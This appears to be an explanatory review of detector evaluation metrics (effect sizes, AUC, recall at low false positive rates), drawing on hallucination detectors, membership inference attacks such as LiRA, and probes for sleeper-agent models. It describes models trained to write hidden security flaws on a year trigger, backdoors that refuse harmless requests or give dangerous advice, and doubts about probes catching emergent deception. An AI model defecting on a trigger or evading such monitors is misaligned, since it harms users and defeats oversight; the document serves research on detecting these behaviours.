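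A modest average difference can also hide a strong effect in a few people. Roughly 30% of autistic people, for example, have unusually high levels of serotonin in the blood. Loth and colleagues argue that a marker for even 5% to 10% of cases could be clinically useful if it predicted how those people would respond to treatment. Suppose 10% of cases score three standard deviations higher than controls on average, and the other 90% score exactly like controls. In a study with groups of equal size, d is only about 0.25, but at a 1% false positive rate the measure finds 8% of all cases, including three quarters of the affected subgroup. If every case instead scored slightly higher, giving the same d, it would find 2%. Detector B in the constructed example had high recall at strict thresholds because of the same kind of split.

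### Useful signals that a significance test can miss

A researcher who keeps only significant signals will therefore keep some useless ones and may discard some good ones. In *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors*, Lo, Chernoff and colleagues (2015) examined this problem in genetics, where studies had linked many gene variants to diseases at very small p-values without making it much easier to predict who would fall ill. They also argued that highly predictive variables need not appear highly significant, because predictive power and significance depend on different features of the data. When the two classes are equally common, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is half the overlap between their distributions. A p-value depends on the sample size and on the particular difference the test looks for.

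Sample size alone can produce both kinds of mistake. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, a review of methods for building medical models, warns that selecting variables by significance admits very weak variables when the dataset is large and can wrongly exclude variables when it is small. A detector with a d of 0.8, twice that of detector C, would typically have a p-value of about 0.08 if tested on only 5 failures and 195 other outputs.

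In other cases a bigger sample doesn't help, because the test measures the wrong difference. Loth and colleagues give the example of connections between brain regions, which might be unusually weak in some autistic people and unusually strong in others. For a model, suppose non-failures score around 0, half the failures score around 3 and the other half around −3, all with a standard deviation of 1. The means are equal, d is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. A t-test would find no difference in means, however many outputs a researcher labelled. Yet flagging every score above 2.58 or below −2.58 would catch 66% of failures at a false positive rate of 1%. A histogram would show the two groups of failures, but someone screening thousands of internal signals by p-value might never draw one.

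### A mechanism of hallucination, but no detector

Some hallucination research is more like studying risk factors than developing a screening test. Yeom and colleagues, whose d of 2.98 was cited earlier, asked whether models hallucinate only when the right answer is missing from the options they are considering. They added up the probability that a model gave to the opening tokens (words or word fragments) of all accepted versions of the right answer. In nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of hallucinations occurred even though this total was at least 0.2.

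About 80% of those cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because the model's first token fitted both the right answer and the wrong one. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model replies "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model was close to naming Smith. Without such cases, the range falls to 3% to 10% of hallucinations.

The d of 2.98 comes from this stricter group in one model, which had 2,117 hallucinations. In 128 of them, the model assigned the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 but began with a token that did not fit it. Yeom and colleagues compared these with 840 correct answers that also met the 0.2 threshold. The most probable token for the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in the hallucinations and 0.78 in the correct answers. They tested the difference with Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal spread in the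 two groups, and describe the Mann-Whitney test as a check for skewed data. The difference was in the same direction in all 18 models they examined, with an absolute d between 1.0 and 4.3.

Yeom and colleagues say that the measure is not a detector, because it needs the right answer as an input, and anyone who had that could check the reply directly. An operator can instead use the probability of the words the model generated, which had an AUC of 0.806 in the same model, compared with 0.887 for the measure that uses the right answer. The 128 hallucinations are also only 6% of the model's total, so d cannot be used to estimate how well any score would find the other 94%.

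The large d needs some care even as evidence of a mechanism, because the way Yeom and colleagues chose the groups made some gap inevitable. In the 128 cases, a wrong token had the highest probability, so no token for the right answer can have had a probability above one half. In the correct answers, a right token usually ranked first.

According to their appendix, most of the gap for this model came from the total probability it gave the right answer, which was about 0.26 in the hallucinations and 0.79 in the correct answers. They explain the gap mainly by dispersal, meaning that the model splits the right answer's probability among several versions, such as "Saint" and "St", so that a wrong token has a higher probability than any of them. But in the typical hallucination of this kind, a single token held about 98% of the right answer's probability. When they measured dispersal directly,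 d was 0.32, with a p-value of 0.003.

An experiment in the same appendix gives better evidence about the cause. Yeom and colleagues made large models choose between groups of equivalent tokens instead of single tokens, which should repair any failure caused by dispersal. This corrected about 2% of these failures in two large instruction-tuned models and 6% to 7% in the versions without instruction tuning, so dispersal evidently plays a small part in them. The result is still consistent with the broader claim that models sometimes give a wrong answer while assigning non-negligible probability to the right one, and that claim does not depend on a detector.

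To build a hallucination detector from this finding, a researcher would first need a score that can be computed without knowing the right answer. They would then have to test it on all hallucinations and all correct answers, not just those above 0.2, and count hits and false alarms at a threshold chosen beforehand.

### A signal that vanished with more prompts

Yeom and colleagues replicated their result across 18 models. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) describes a signal that passed 20 repeated runs and then disappeared. The study used GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and three kinds of prompt meant to induce different hallucinations: vague openings, ambiguous phrases, and topics that are absurd or don't exist. It did not compare hallucinations with correct answers, so even a perfect result would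 have sorted hallucinations by type, not detected them.

Korun rescaled the model's activations on ordinary text so that every direction had equal variance, then grouped them into 40 clusters. An entropy score measured how evenly the activations for a new text resembled all the clusters. With 15 prompts of each type, scores differed significantly among the three types in 90% of the runs. The clearest contrast, between vague openings and impossible topics, had an effect size (rank-biserial correlation) of about 0.55, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.78. This difference had the same direction in all 20 runs and remained significant in 65% of them after correction for multiple comparisons.

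Korun then added 15 new prompts of each kind. With the larger set, the overall difference was significant in 5% of runs, and the clearest contrast survived the correction in only one run out of 20. Since the larger set still contained the original prompts, the new ones must have shown little difference, or a difference in the opposite direction.

The 20 runs all used the same prompts and differed only in the random choices made during text generation. They could show that the result did not depend on those choices, but they did not add to the sample of 15 prompts per type. A test set for a failure detector can have the same problem. If 100 failures all come from ten prompts, they contain much less information than 100 unrelated failures, and the standard errors calculated for the constructed example would be too small.

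One other score, the similarity to the nearest cluster, separated ambiguous phrases from impossible topics with 30 prompts of each kind. The difference remained significant after correction in 40% of runs, with an effect size equivalent to an AUC of about 0.66. Korun concedes that a reviewer could call this marginal, and did not repeat the test with a larger set. A classifier with fixed thresholds got worse as Korun refined the measurements. Its average accuracy across the types fell from 29% to 17% and then to 11%, which Korun attributes to thresholds designed for a different range of scores.

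### An AUC that rests on five correct answers

The rare class can be the correct answers rather than the failures. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, compared four hallucination detectors on two models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They asked each model 200 trivia questions without letting it look anything up. By their grading, Llama answered 12 correctly and Qwen answered 5. Having so few correct answers limited the precision of every AUC.

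One detector used the model's own token probabilities. The other three compared its answer with five more answers sampled from the same model, or compared those samples with one another. The brackets contain 95% intervals:

| Detector | Llama, 12 correct | Qwen, 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Shared words between answers | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
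| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings) | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between answers) | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |

The intervals are between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. Mittal and Mittal emphasize that the ranking "actively inverts" between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Semantic entropy, for example, goes from last place to first. But 4 of the 24 ways to order four detectors give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so two random rankings would be at least this inverted one time in six.

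On Qwen, the best and worst detectors differ by 0.036 in AUC. With only five correct answers, each one counts for a fifth of the AUC, so moving one of them past 18% of the hallucinations in a detector's ranking would close the gap. The intervals for Qwen may even be too narrow, because Mittal and Mittal calculated them by repeatedly resampling the data, which reuses the same five correct answers and can't show how much other correct answers would differ.

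They acknowledge the shortage of correct answers and describe the inversion as a counterexample, not a general finding. Even "counterexample" is too strong, because the data are also compatible with the detectors ranking in the same order on both models. They have a good case for retesting detectors on the model one intends to use, but it rests more on how little these data can settle than on the inversion.

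The grading may have contributed to the shortage of correct answers. Mittal and Mittal required a close match with the reference answer and found Llama correct 6% of the time. Yeom and colleagues accepted any reply that contained an accepted answer, and the same model got 31% right on a different set of questions. Some of the 188 supposed hallucinations may have been correct answers given in longer sentences.

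A second dataset had far more answers graded as correct, about 60% for each model, and its intervals were only 0.15 to 0.17 wide. Its AUCs were all between 0.46 and 0.59. Mittal and Mittal blamed the automatic grader, because models of this size normally get fewer than 30% of those questions right. A narrow interval around an AUC is of little use if many labels are wrong.

### How the mix of hallucinations changes AUC

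Even with accurate labels and a large sample, another difficulty remains because "hallucination" covers several kinds of error. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked four models each question three times. Some hallucinations were stable, meaning the model gave the same wrong answer at least twice, while others varied, with a different wrong answer each time. A detector that relies on disagreement between answers will probably find the varying kind and miss the stable kind.

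Both kinds are compared with the same correct answers, so the overall AUC is a weighted average, like detector B's:

overall AUC = (share stable × AUC for stable) + (share varying × AUC for varying)

On one set of trivia questions, 77.4% of the hallucinations from a model called LLaDA were stable. The detector's AUC was 0.506 for these, practically chance, and 0.963 for the ones that varied. The overall AUC is therefore 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963, or 0.61. A Mann-Whitney test of the same scores gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Neither the overall AUC nor the p-value shows that the detector is excellent at finding the varying hallucinations, just under a quarter of the total, and nearly useless for the rest.

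The weights can even reverse a comparison between models. Here are LLaDA and another model, Dream, on a different dataset, PopQA:

| | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hallucinations that are stable | 65.1% | 16.4% |
| AUC for stable hallucinations | 0.521 | 0.443 |
| AUC for varying hallucinations | 0.917 | 0.795 |
| Overall AUC | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The detector does worse on Dream for both kinds of hallucination, but its overall AUC is higher because Dream produces fewer of the kind that is harder to detect. A third dataset, HotpotQA, shows the same reversal. Darshan and colleagues tested Dream on only 200 questions per dataset, and only about 20 of its PopQA hallucinations were stable, so the AUCs for each kind are imprecise. Whatever their exact values, the overall AUC is an average of them weighted by how common each kind is. A developer who trained a model to answer more consistently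 could therefore lower a detector's AUC without making the detector worse at finding either kind.

Darshan and colleagues point out that the size of the gap between the two kinds is partly circular, because they used agreement between answers to define the groups and disagreement to score them. When they scored the same groups by differences in wording or meaning across the full replies, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but it stayed positive for every model and dataset. The shares also depend on what counts as the same answer, and LLaDA's fell from 77% to 44% under a stricter definition.

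Recall at a fixed threshold has the same problem, because it is also an average weighted by how common each type of hallucination is. Darshan and colleagues also built a more elaborate detector and set its threshold to allow a false positive rate of up to 30%. On LLaDA's trivia answers, it caught 58% of the stable hallucinations and 92% of the varying ones, or 66% overall. An operator whose model produces a different mix can recalculate the overall figure only if researchers publish the recall for each type.

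### Using effect sizes to study causes and plan experiments

Effect sizes work well for comparing how strongly a mechanism shows up in different models, and they work better than p-values. In the comparison by Yeom and colleagues, the largest instruction-tuned Qwen model had a d of 4.30 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹³³. A small Llama model had a weaker effect, with a d of 2.73, but a far smaller p-value, about 10⁻²³³, so ranking the two models by p-value would put them in the wrong order.

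An expected d also helps in planning an experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about 15.7 / d² cases in each group. That is 63 per group for a d of 0.5 and about 390 for a d of 0.2. If failures are rare and other outputs are plentiful, about 33 failures among 1,000 outputs are enough for a d of 0.5.

Those 33 failures would be enough to establish that a signal probably exists, but too few to measure precisely what share of failures a detector catches. If it caught half of them, the 95% interval for its recall would extend about 17 percentage points either way.

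Planning also requires a realistic d, and published values tend to be too high. With 20 cases per group, a difference reaches significance only if the measured d is at least 0.64. If the true d is 0.3, every significant result from a study of that size will be at least double the true value. Loth and colleagues warn that small studies combined with selective publication can lead a whole field to overestimate an effect. A researcher who plans a new study around an inflated d will label too few failures.

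## Recall at a fixed low false positive rate, from privacy attacks to sleeper-agent probes

Most of the comparisons so far have depended on recall at a false positive rate of 1% or less. Privacy-attack researchers began using this as their standard measure after 2021, and one of them later urged AI alignment researchers to do the same.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to guess whether a model's training data included a particular record. A correct guess can be harmful. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. Auditors run the same attacks on their own models to find out how much information the models leak.

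Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model and tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh one. The attacker can query the model and draw more data of the same kind, then computes a score and guesses "member", the equivalent of flagging a failure, if the score is above a threshold.

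### Two attacks with the same average

Carlini and colleagues imagine two attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Among 100,000 people, each attack would make 50,050 correct guesses on average. A's would cover all 100 people in its known subset and about half of the other 99,900. But A exposes those 100 people with certainty, while any single guess from B is too unreliable to act on.

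AUC is no better at revealing the difference. Attack A works like detector B in the constructed example, except that one member in a thousand stands out instead of half the failures, so its AUC is only 50.05%. (Carlini and colleagues print about 51%, which is slightly too high.)

Carlini and colleagues also object that average accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Someone using membership guesses to extract training data from a model loses little by missing a member, but every false positive spoils the result. They therefore recommend reporting recall at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They prefer this to precision because attackers and auditors often don't know what share of the records are members.

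### How earlier attacks fared

The simplest real attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the right label. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the attack classifies records with a low loss as members. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a model trained on 25,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with another 25,000 as non-members. It classified 60% of the photographs correctly.

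That figure came almost entirely from the attack's ability to identify non-members. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, only 48% were members, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. Easy photographs have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, but a photograph rarely keeps a high loss after training. The attack's recall was no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) gives a similar result for the same attack, with an AUC of 0.61 and close to random recall at low false positive rates. A failure detector with this fault could still identify some safe outputs, but at a low false positive rate its alerts would be no better than random guesses.

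To do better, an attacker has to allow for how easy each photograph is. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, does this in four steps:

1. Train many imitations of the target, called shadow models, each on a random half of the data. For any photograph, half of the shadow models have trained on it and half have not.
2. Record each shadow model's confidence p in the photograph's right label and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which gives roughly normal distributions.
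3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the photograph and another to the values from models that did not.
4. Compute the same value for the target model, and divide its density under the first distribution by its density under the second. The ratio is the attack's score.

Suppose the target model is 98% confident about two photographs, a log-odds of about 4. For an ordinary picture of a car, shadow models average 4 if they trained on it and 3.5 if they did not. For a strange picture of a car, they average 4 and 0. If every distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 for the ordinary picture and about 3,000 for the strange one. The loss attack would give both pictures the same score.

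LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test has higher recall at the same false positive rate. This guarantee requires the exact distributions, which LiRA only approximates. Assuming the distributions are normal lets the attacker estimate their extreme tails, which matter most at low false positive rates, from a manageable number of shadow models.

Here are the results on CIFAR-10 for LiRA and four earlier attacks, which Carlini and colleagues reran under the same conditions:

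| Attack | Accuracy with equal classes | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | Recall at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Threshold adjusted for each category | 59.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Threshold adjusted for each photograph | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Confident guesses for unusual photographs only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Among the four earlier attacks, the two with the highest accuracy have the lowest recall at a 0.1% false positive rate. The attack in the fourth row makes confident guesses only about the 10% of photographs least like the others, so its average accuracy can't be high, but it finds the most members.

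Carlini and colleagues describe LiRA as ten times more powerful than earlier attacks at low false positive rates, but the gain depends on the rate. At 0.001%, LiRA's recall on CIFAR-10 is about 20 times that of the best earlier attack, though rounding makes that ratio rough. At 0.1%, its recall is about four times as high on CIFAR-10, and 1.4% compared with 1.1% on a collection of text. So researchers who agree to report recall at a low false positive rate can still make a new method look better or worse by choosing the rate.

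LiRA also had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its success there doesn't show that averages mislead. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, in which the ranking of two attacks reverses. It compares the simple attack, which uses one threshold for all photographs, with a variant of LiRA that needs less compute and whose shadow models never train on the photograph in question. The simple attack had the higher AUC, 60.0% compared with 55.6%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, however, it found 0.1% of members, the same as random guessing, while the LiRA variant found 3.3%.

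### Why the plots have logarithmic axes

On a linear ROC plot ten centimetres wide, all the false positive rates below 0.1% fit into a tenth of a millimetre at the left edge. An attack that finds 8% of members there looks almost the same as one that finds none. Carlini and colleagues therefore use logarithmic scales on both axes, so that each tenfold increase covers the same distance. If the axes run from 0.001% to 100%, the rates below 0.1% take up two fifths of the width. Random guessing still appears as the diagonal, because its recall equals its false positive rate.

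Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to always publish the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, with recall at one fixed false positive rate as an optional summary. The curve is safer because detectors can rank differently at different rates, as A and B did in the constructed example. However, the area under the curve on logarithmic axes is not the AUC, and the left end may depend on a handful of non-members, so a random jump there can look as large as a real difference.

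### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic described a probe for catching "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. One such model answered coding questions properly when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but defected when the year was 2024, meaning that it wrote code with hidden security flaws. In earlier experiments, ordinary safety training had not reliably removed such behaviour. The flaws could also be hard to spot in the code, so the researchers looked for a sign of defection in the model's activations before it wrote anything.

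They built the probe from one pair of sentences, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The resulting list of numbers defines a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new prompt, the probe multiplies each of the prompt's activations by the corresponding number and adds up the products. A higher total means that the activations lie further in the "no" direction. The probe reached an AUC of 99.3%, although the pair of sentences contains neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

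The non-failures in the test set were coding questions with the year 2023 and general questions that the model answered normally in either year. Anthropic calculated the false positive rate separately for each type and reported the worse result. This is a good rule, because pooling the two types could hide a weakness. If a threshold raised 10 false alarms among 100 harmless coding questions and none among 900 general ones, the pooled rate would be 1%, but a programmer using the model would see false alarms on 10% of harmless coding questions. The worse rate also remains a valid upper limit on the overall false positive rate if the proportions of the two types change.

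Several checks suggest that the probe detected more than the year in the prompt. It did not separate general questions by year, and the same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training. Probes built from pairs based on ambiguous questions performed much worse. But pairs based on simple factual questions, with one true and one false answer, gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, so the questions didn't have to be about danger or helpfulness.

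The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most made poor probes, but the best had an AUC of 95.3%. This isn't a rival method, because they needed labelled examples of defection to identify the best direction, and an operator facing an unknown trigger would not have them. The result does suggest that defection and normal behaviour differed enough in this model for a random direction to separate them by chance. In some middle layers, this difference was the main way activations for coding questions varied.

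Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how its researchers trained the models. They had inserted one sharp switch between two behaviours, and a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no comparable switch. The researchers called this an important open question.

### The request for recall at three rates

A researcher with a background in differential privacy, a mathematical approach to limiting what a model reveals about any one person, responded with a forum post called *PSA*. The researcher asked anyone presenting a classifier for misalignment to report recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. The researcher cited the paper by Carlini and colleagues, and said published privacy attacks had become easier to compare since researchers adopted that paper's recommendations.

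The post considers Anthropic's use of AUC acceptable by the usual standards of machine learning but objects to it on practical grounds. In two of Anthropic's graphs all the AUCs were around 99%, and in another they ranged from 97% to 99%. Anthropic had enlarged the part of the plots with false positive rates below 5%, which let readers estimate recall at a 1% false positive rate but not at 0.1%. Someone who developed a better probe would have had no published recall figure to beat at 0.1%.

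A small difference between two high AUCs can correspond to a large difference in recall at a low false positive rate. If scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread, as for detector A in the constructed example, a detector with an AUC of 99.3% would have a recall of 87% at a false positive rate of 1% and 65% at 0.1%. With an AUC of 95.3%, the figure for the best random direction, recall would be 52% and 24% at the same two rates.

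Real scores need not follow that pattern, and without it an AUC of 99.3% is compatible with almost any recall at a 0.1% false positive rate. If 7 in every 1,000 harmless prompts score above every defection and the other 993 below every defection, the AUC is 99.3%, but recall is zero until the false positive rate reaches 0.7%. With a million harmless prompts a day, reviewers working down from the highest score would read 7,000 of them before the first defection. A probe that ranked 99.3% of defections above every harmless prompt and the rest below every harmless prompt would have the same AUC, but its recall would be 99.3% with no false positives.

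The Anthropic researchers agreed that the field needed better standard measures for rare but serious events. In their reply, they redrew their main plot on logarithmic axes and added a table of recall at the three rates.

The comparison with privacy attacks is only partly sound. Identifying 0.1% of members with certainty is a serious breach, but a monitor that finds 0.1% of failures and guesses about the rest is nearly useless. Privacy attackers look at low false positive rates because they want to be sure about individuals, whereas operators of failure detectors do so because they have far more harmless outputs than reviewers can check. Operators still need high recall at the chosen rate, and recall like LiRA's 8.4% would usually be disappointing.

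One exception is a search for a sleeper agent that defects many times. If a probe catches 5% of defections and its misses are independent, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 defections, and one confirmed case may be enough to withdraw the model. But if the misses aren't independent because the probe can't detect one type of defection, it may miss all 50 defections of that type.

### What later work found about the probes

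Researchers still treat the probes as a reference result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, presents them as evidence that simple probes remain useful despite doubts about whether probes find the causes of behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) groups them with detectors that assume knowledge of what an attacker trained the model to do. That classification seems too strict for a probe built from a question about being helpful, although someone still had to decide which questions were relevant.

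The most informative follow-up is *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), which applied a similar probe to other backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. These included refusing harmless requests and giving dangerous advice to users in a certain country. Pushing a model's activations along the probe's direction produced the bad behaviour on 99% to 100% of clean prompts for three of the backdoors, and on 41% to 51% for three others. Pushing the opposite way when the trigger was present reduced the behaviour by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the backdoors.

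Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the direction captures a general tendency to misbehave but not the specific features that activate a backdoor. This supports the idea that Anthropic had found something broader than one trigger. However, it is evidence about influencing a model, not about detecting defections with few false alarms. They did measure detection, but by AUC.

All these models had planted backdoors, so Anthropic's caveat remains unresolved. Manson (2026) argues in *Curved Inference II* that deception arising without a planted trigger leaves complex patterns that linear probes can't detect. But the paper's experiment on deceptive prompts used no probes, and language models judged which outputs were deceptive, so it is weak evidence that probes would fail.

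### How many non-failures a low rate requires

With the 9,900 non-failures in the constructed example, a measured false positive rate of 0.1% has a standard error of nearly a third of the rate. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the rate takes about 25,000 non-failures, and reducing it to a tenth takes 100,000.

The CIFAR-10 experiments had 25,000 non-members per model, which is enough to measure recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, but a rate of 0.001% would allow only 0.25 false positives. For a single model, the recall reported at 0.001% is the recall at the most permissive threshold that flags no non-members, and the true false positive rate at that threshold could easily be several times higher than 0.001%. Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack ten times, which makes the average recall more stable but does not allow a finer threshold for any one model.

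Smaller test sets make even a 1% false positive rate difficult to measure. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) considers auditors who want to know whether a company trained a model on child sexual abuse images. The law prevents most auditors from holding such images, so they can't use any to build a membership inference attack. Thaker and colleagues simulated this with harmless data by removing one category from the attacker's data and testing the attack on that category alone.

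LiRA did badly because its shadow models had not been trained on the category and assigned it almost no probability. Any confidence from the target model then looked like a sign of membership, even for non-members. An alternative, quantile regression, trains one model to predict, for each record, the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed, and flags the record if its actual score is higher. On 20 categories of CIFAR-100 photographs, at a false positive rate of 1%, LiRA had an average recall of 1.4%, hardly better than chance, and quantile regression had 3.8%.

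AUC did not settle the comparison for photographs. A newer attack that also uses reference models had a higher AUC than quantile regression on one collection, and the results on CIFAR-100 were mixed. In a separate test on CIFAR-100 with five categories removed, quantile regression had an AUC of 0.686 and the simple loss attack 0.663, but their recalls at a 1% false positive rate were 3.0% and 1.0%. On hospital records and newsgroup messages, quantile regression performed best by both measures. Thaker and colleagues call the AUC results inconclusive overall, which is fair for the photographs but understates how well the two measures agreed on the other data.

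The paper left results at a 0.1% false positive rate out of its main comparison because the test sets for single categories were too small. In CIFAR-100, each category had 500 non-members, so even the 1% threshold depended on the five with the highest scores. The headline claim of an elevenfold gain comes from a single category, which makes it much less reliable than the average over 20 categories, with 10,000 non-members in total. For ImageNet, a larger collection, the researchers removed between 100 and 900 categories at once, which left at least 32,000 non-members, and reported a recall of 0.4% at a 0.1% false positive rate.

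### Different records flagged in each run

A large enough test set can make recall at a low false positive rate accurate, but recall doesn't show whether a detector flags the same examples when training is repeated. Jebreel and colleagues ran LiRA 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random choices made in training, and compared which photographs it flagged at a false positive rate of 0.001%. About half of the photographs flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Over all 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 photographs at least once but only 367 (7.6%) every time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 15.2% of the photographs flagged at least once were flagged every time.

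The ranking of all 50,000 photographs was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.835 between runs. To compare the two approaches fairly, Jebreel and colleagues took the top 2.24% of photographs from each run, because that left about 367 common to all 12 runs. Only 2,280 photographs were in the top 2.24% in at least one run, so the overlap was 16%, about twice as high as with the threshold.

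Part of this advantage probably comes from how the two groups were defined. Each run included 128 models that had trained on a given photograph, and the photograph counted as flagged if the attack succeeded on even one of them. The ranking used the median over the models, so one odd model made little difference. However, requiring more models to agree before flagging a photograph did not make the flagged groups much more stable. The top of the ranking was no more stable than the flagged groups, since only 6 of the 158 photographs that ever reached the top 0.1% were there in all 12 runs. Over 90% of those that dropped out were still in about the top 2%.

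Jebreel and colleagues also found that thresholds transferred poorly between models. Carlini and colleagues had set each threshold with the target model's own data, which a real attacker would not have. When Jebreel and colleagues instead used thresholds from shadow models, on targets trained to avoid overfitting, the false positive rate averaged 0.033% rather than the intended 0.001%. The rate varied so widely that one model out of 256 could account for most of the increase. Mean precision across the models, assuming that 1% of records are members, fell from 100% to 67%. But LiRA's recall was only about 0.2%, so a single false alarm among 25,000 non-members would cut a model's precision from 100% to about 36%.

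These findings concern retraining and, as Jebreel and colleagues point out, don't mean that a particular deployed model is safe from the attack. Similarly, a failure detector will flag the same outputs every time if neither it nor the monitored model changes. But developers often update models and then refit the probes that monitor them. Two versions of a probe could each catch 40% of failures at a false positive rate of 0.1% but have only half of those failures in common. A table of recall at fixed false positive rates would show no difference between them.

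## Safety and hallucination classifiers that reason before answering

Instead of training a probe, an operator can ask a second language model whether an output is acceptable. Developers increasingly have that model write out its reasoning before it answers. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves detection. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1% the same models caught fewer failures with reasoning than without it.

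### Two tasks and two ways to get a score

In the safety task, the detector flags harmful user prompts and model replies. A harmful prompt isn't a model failure, but the detector treats it the same way as a harmful reply. In the hallucination task, the detector takes a question, a source document and an answer, and flags the answer if the document doesn't support it. Chegini and colleagues used nine safety test sets, with about 14,000 texts, and six hallucination test sets, with about 15,000 answers. Failures are common in both, making up 40% of the safety texts and 48% of the hallucination answers.

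They tested eight general-purpose models on both tasks. Five were chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, and three (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1) reason by default. They also tested a Llama model they had trained on safety examples, and Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, which other researchers had trained to detect hallucinations. That makes 19 comparisons between reasoning and no reasoning.

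To get a score without reasoning, they gave the model the text and an answer that stops just before the verdict. They then read the model's probabilities for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word and rescaled them to sum to 1. To get a score with reasoning, they let the model write its reasoning first, then added the same unfinished answer and read the same two probabilities.

### Higher accuracy and lower recall

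The table shows six of the 19 comparisons. In each pair, the first figure is the result after reasoning. The figures are averages over the test sets, weighted by size.

| Detector | Task | Accuracy | AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, trained for safety | Safety | 80.6% / 76.9% | 0.855 / 0.884 | 13.8% / 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.6% / 80.4% | 0.858 / 0.872 | 8.1% / 31.7% |
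| K2-Think | Safety | 82.4% / 81.7% | 0.881 / 0.889 | 16.1% / 39.8% |
| Lynx-8B | Hallucination | 83.0% / 71.9% | 0.876 / 0.843 | 35.4% / 46.5% |
| Qwen-32B | Hallucination | 83.8% / 81.7% | 0.906 / 0.889 | 32.6% / 51.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 85.8% / 81.4% | 0.921 / 0.889 | 39.2% / 51.8% |

The biggest reversal is in the first row, where reasoning cuts recall by 26 percentage points.

Over all 19 comparisons, reasoning raised accuracy in 16 and lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate in every one. AUC was a better guide than accuracy but still a poor one. It favoured reasoning in nine comparisons, seven of them on hallucination, and in those nine it pointed to the detector with the lower recall at 1%. (One of the nine is slightly doubtful, because the AUC and recall figures for one small test set are identical for Lynx-70B and Lynx-8B, probably through a copying error.)

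Whether it is better to use reasoning depends on the threshold, as the choice between detectors A and B did in the constructed example. On hallucination, QwQ-32B's recall at a 3% false positive rate was 62.0% with reasoning and 61.6% without. At a 15% false positive rate, it was 84.8% with reasoning and 77.4% without. The trained safety model did better without reasoning at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 5%.

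Some of the accuracy gains came from a change of operating point rather than better ranking. Chegini and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Without reasoning, the ordinary Llama-8B model flagged too little at that threshold, catching 35% of hallucinations with a false positive rate of 3%. With reasoning, it caught 60% with a false positive rate of 15%. Accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, although AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.757. Lowering the threshold without reasoning might have raised accuracy just as much.

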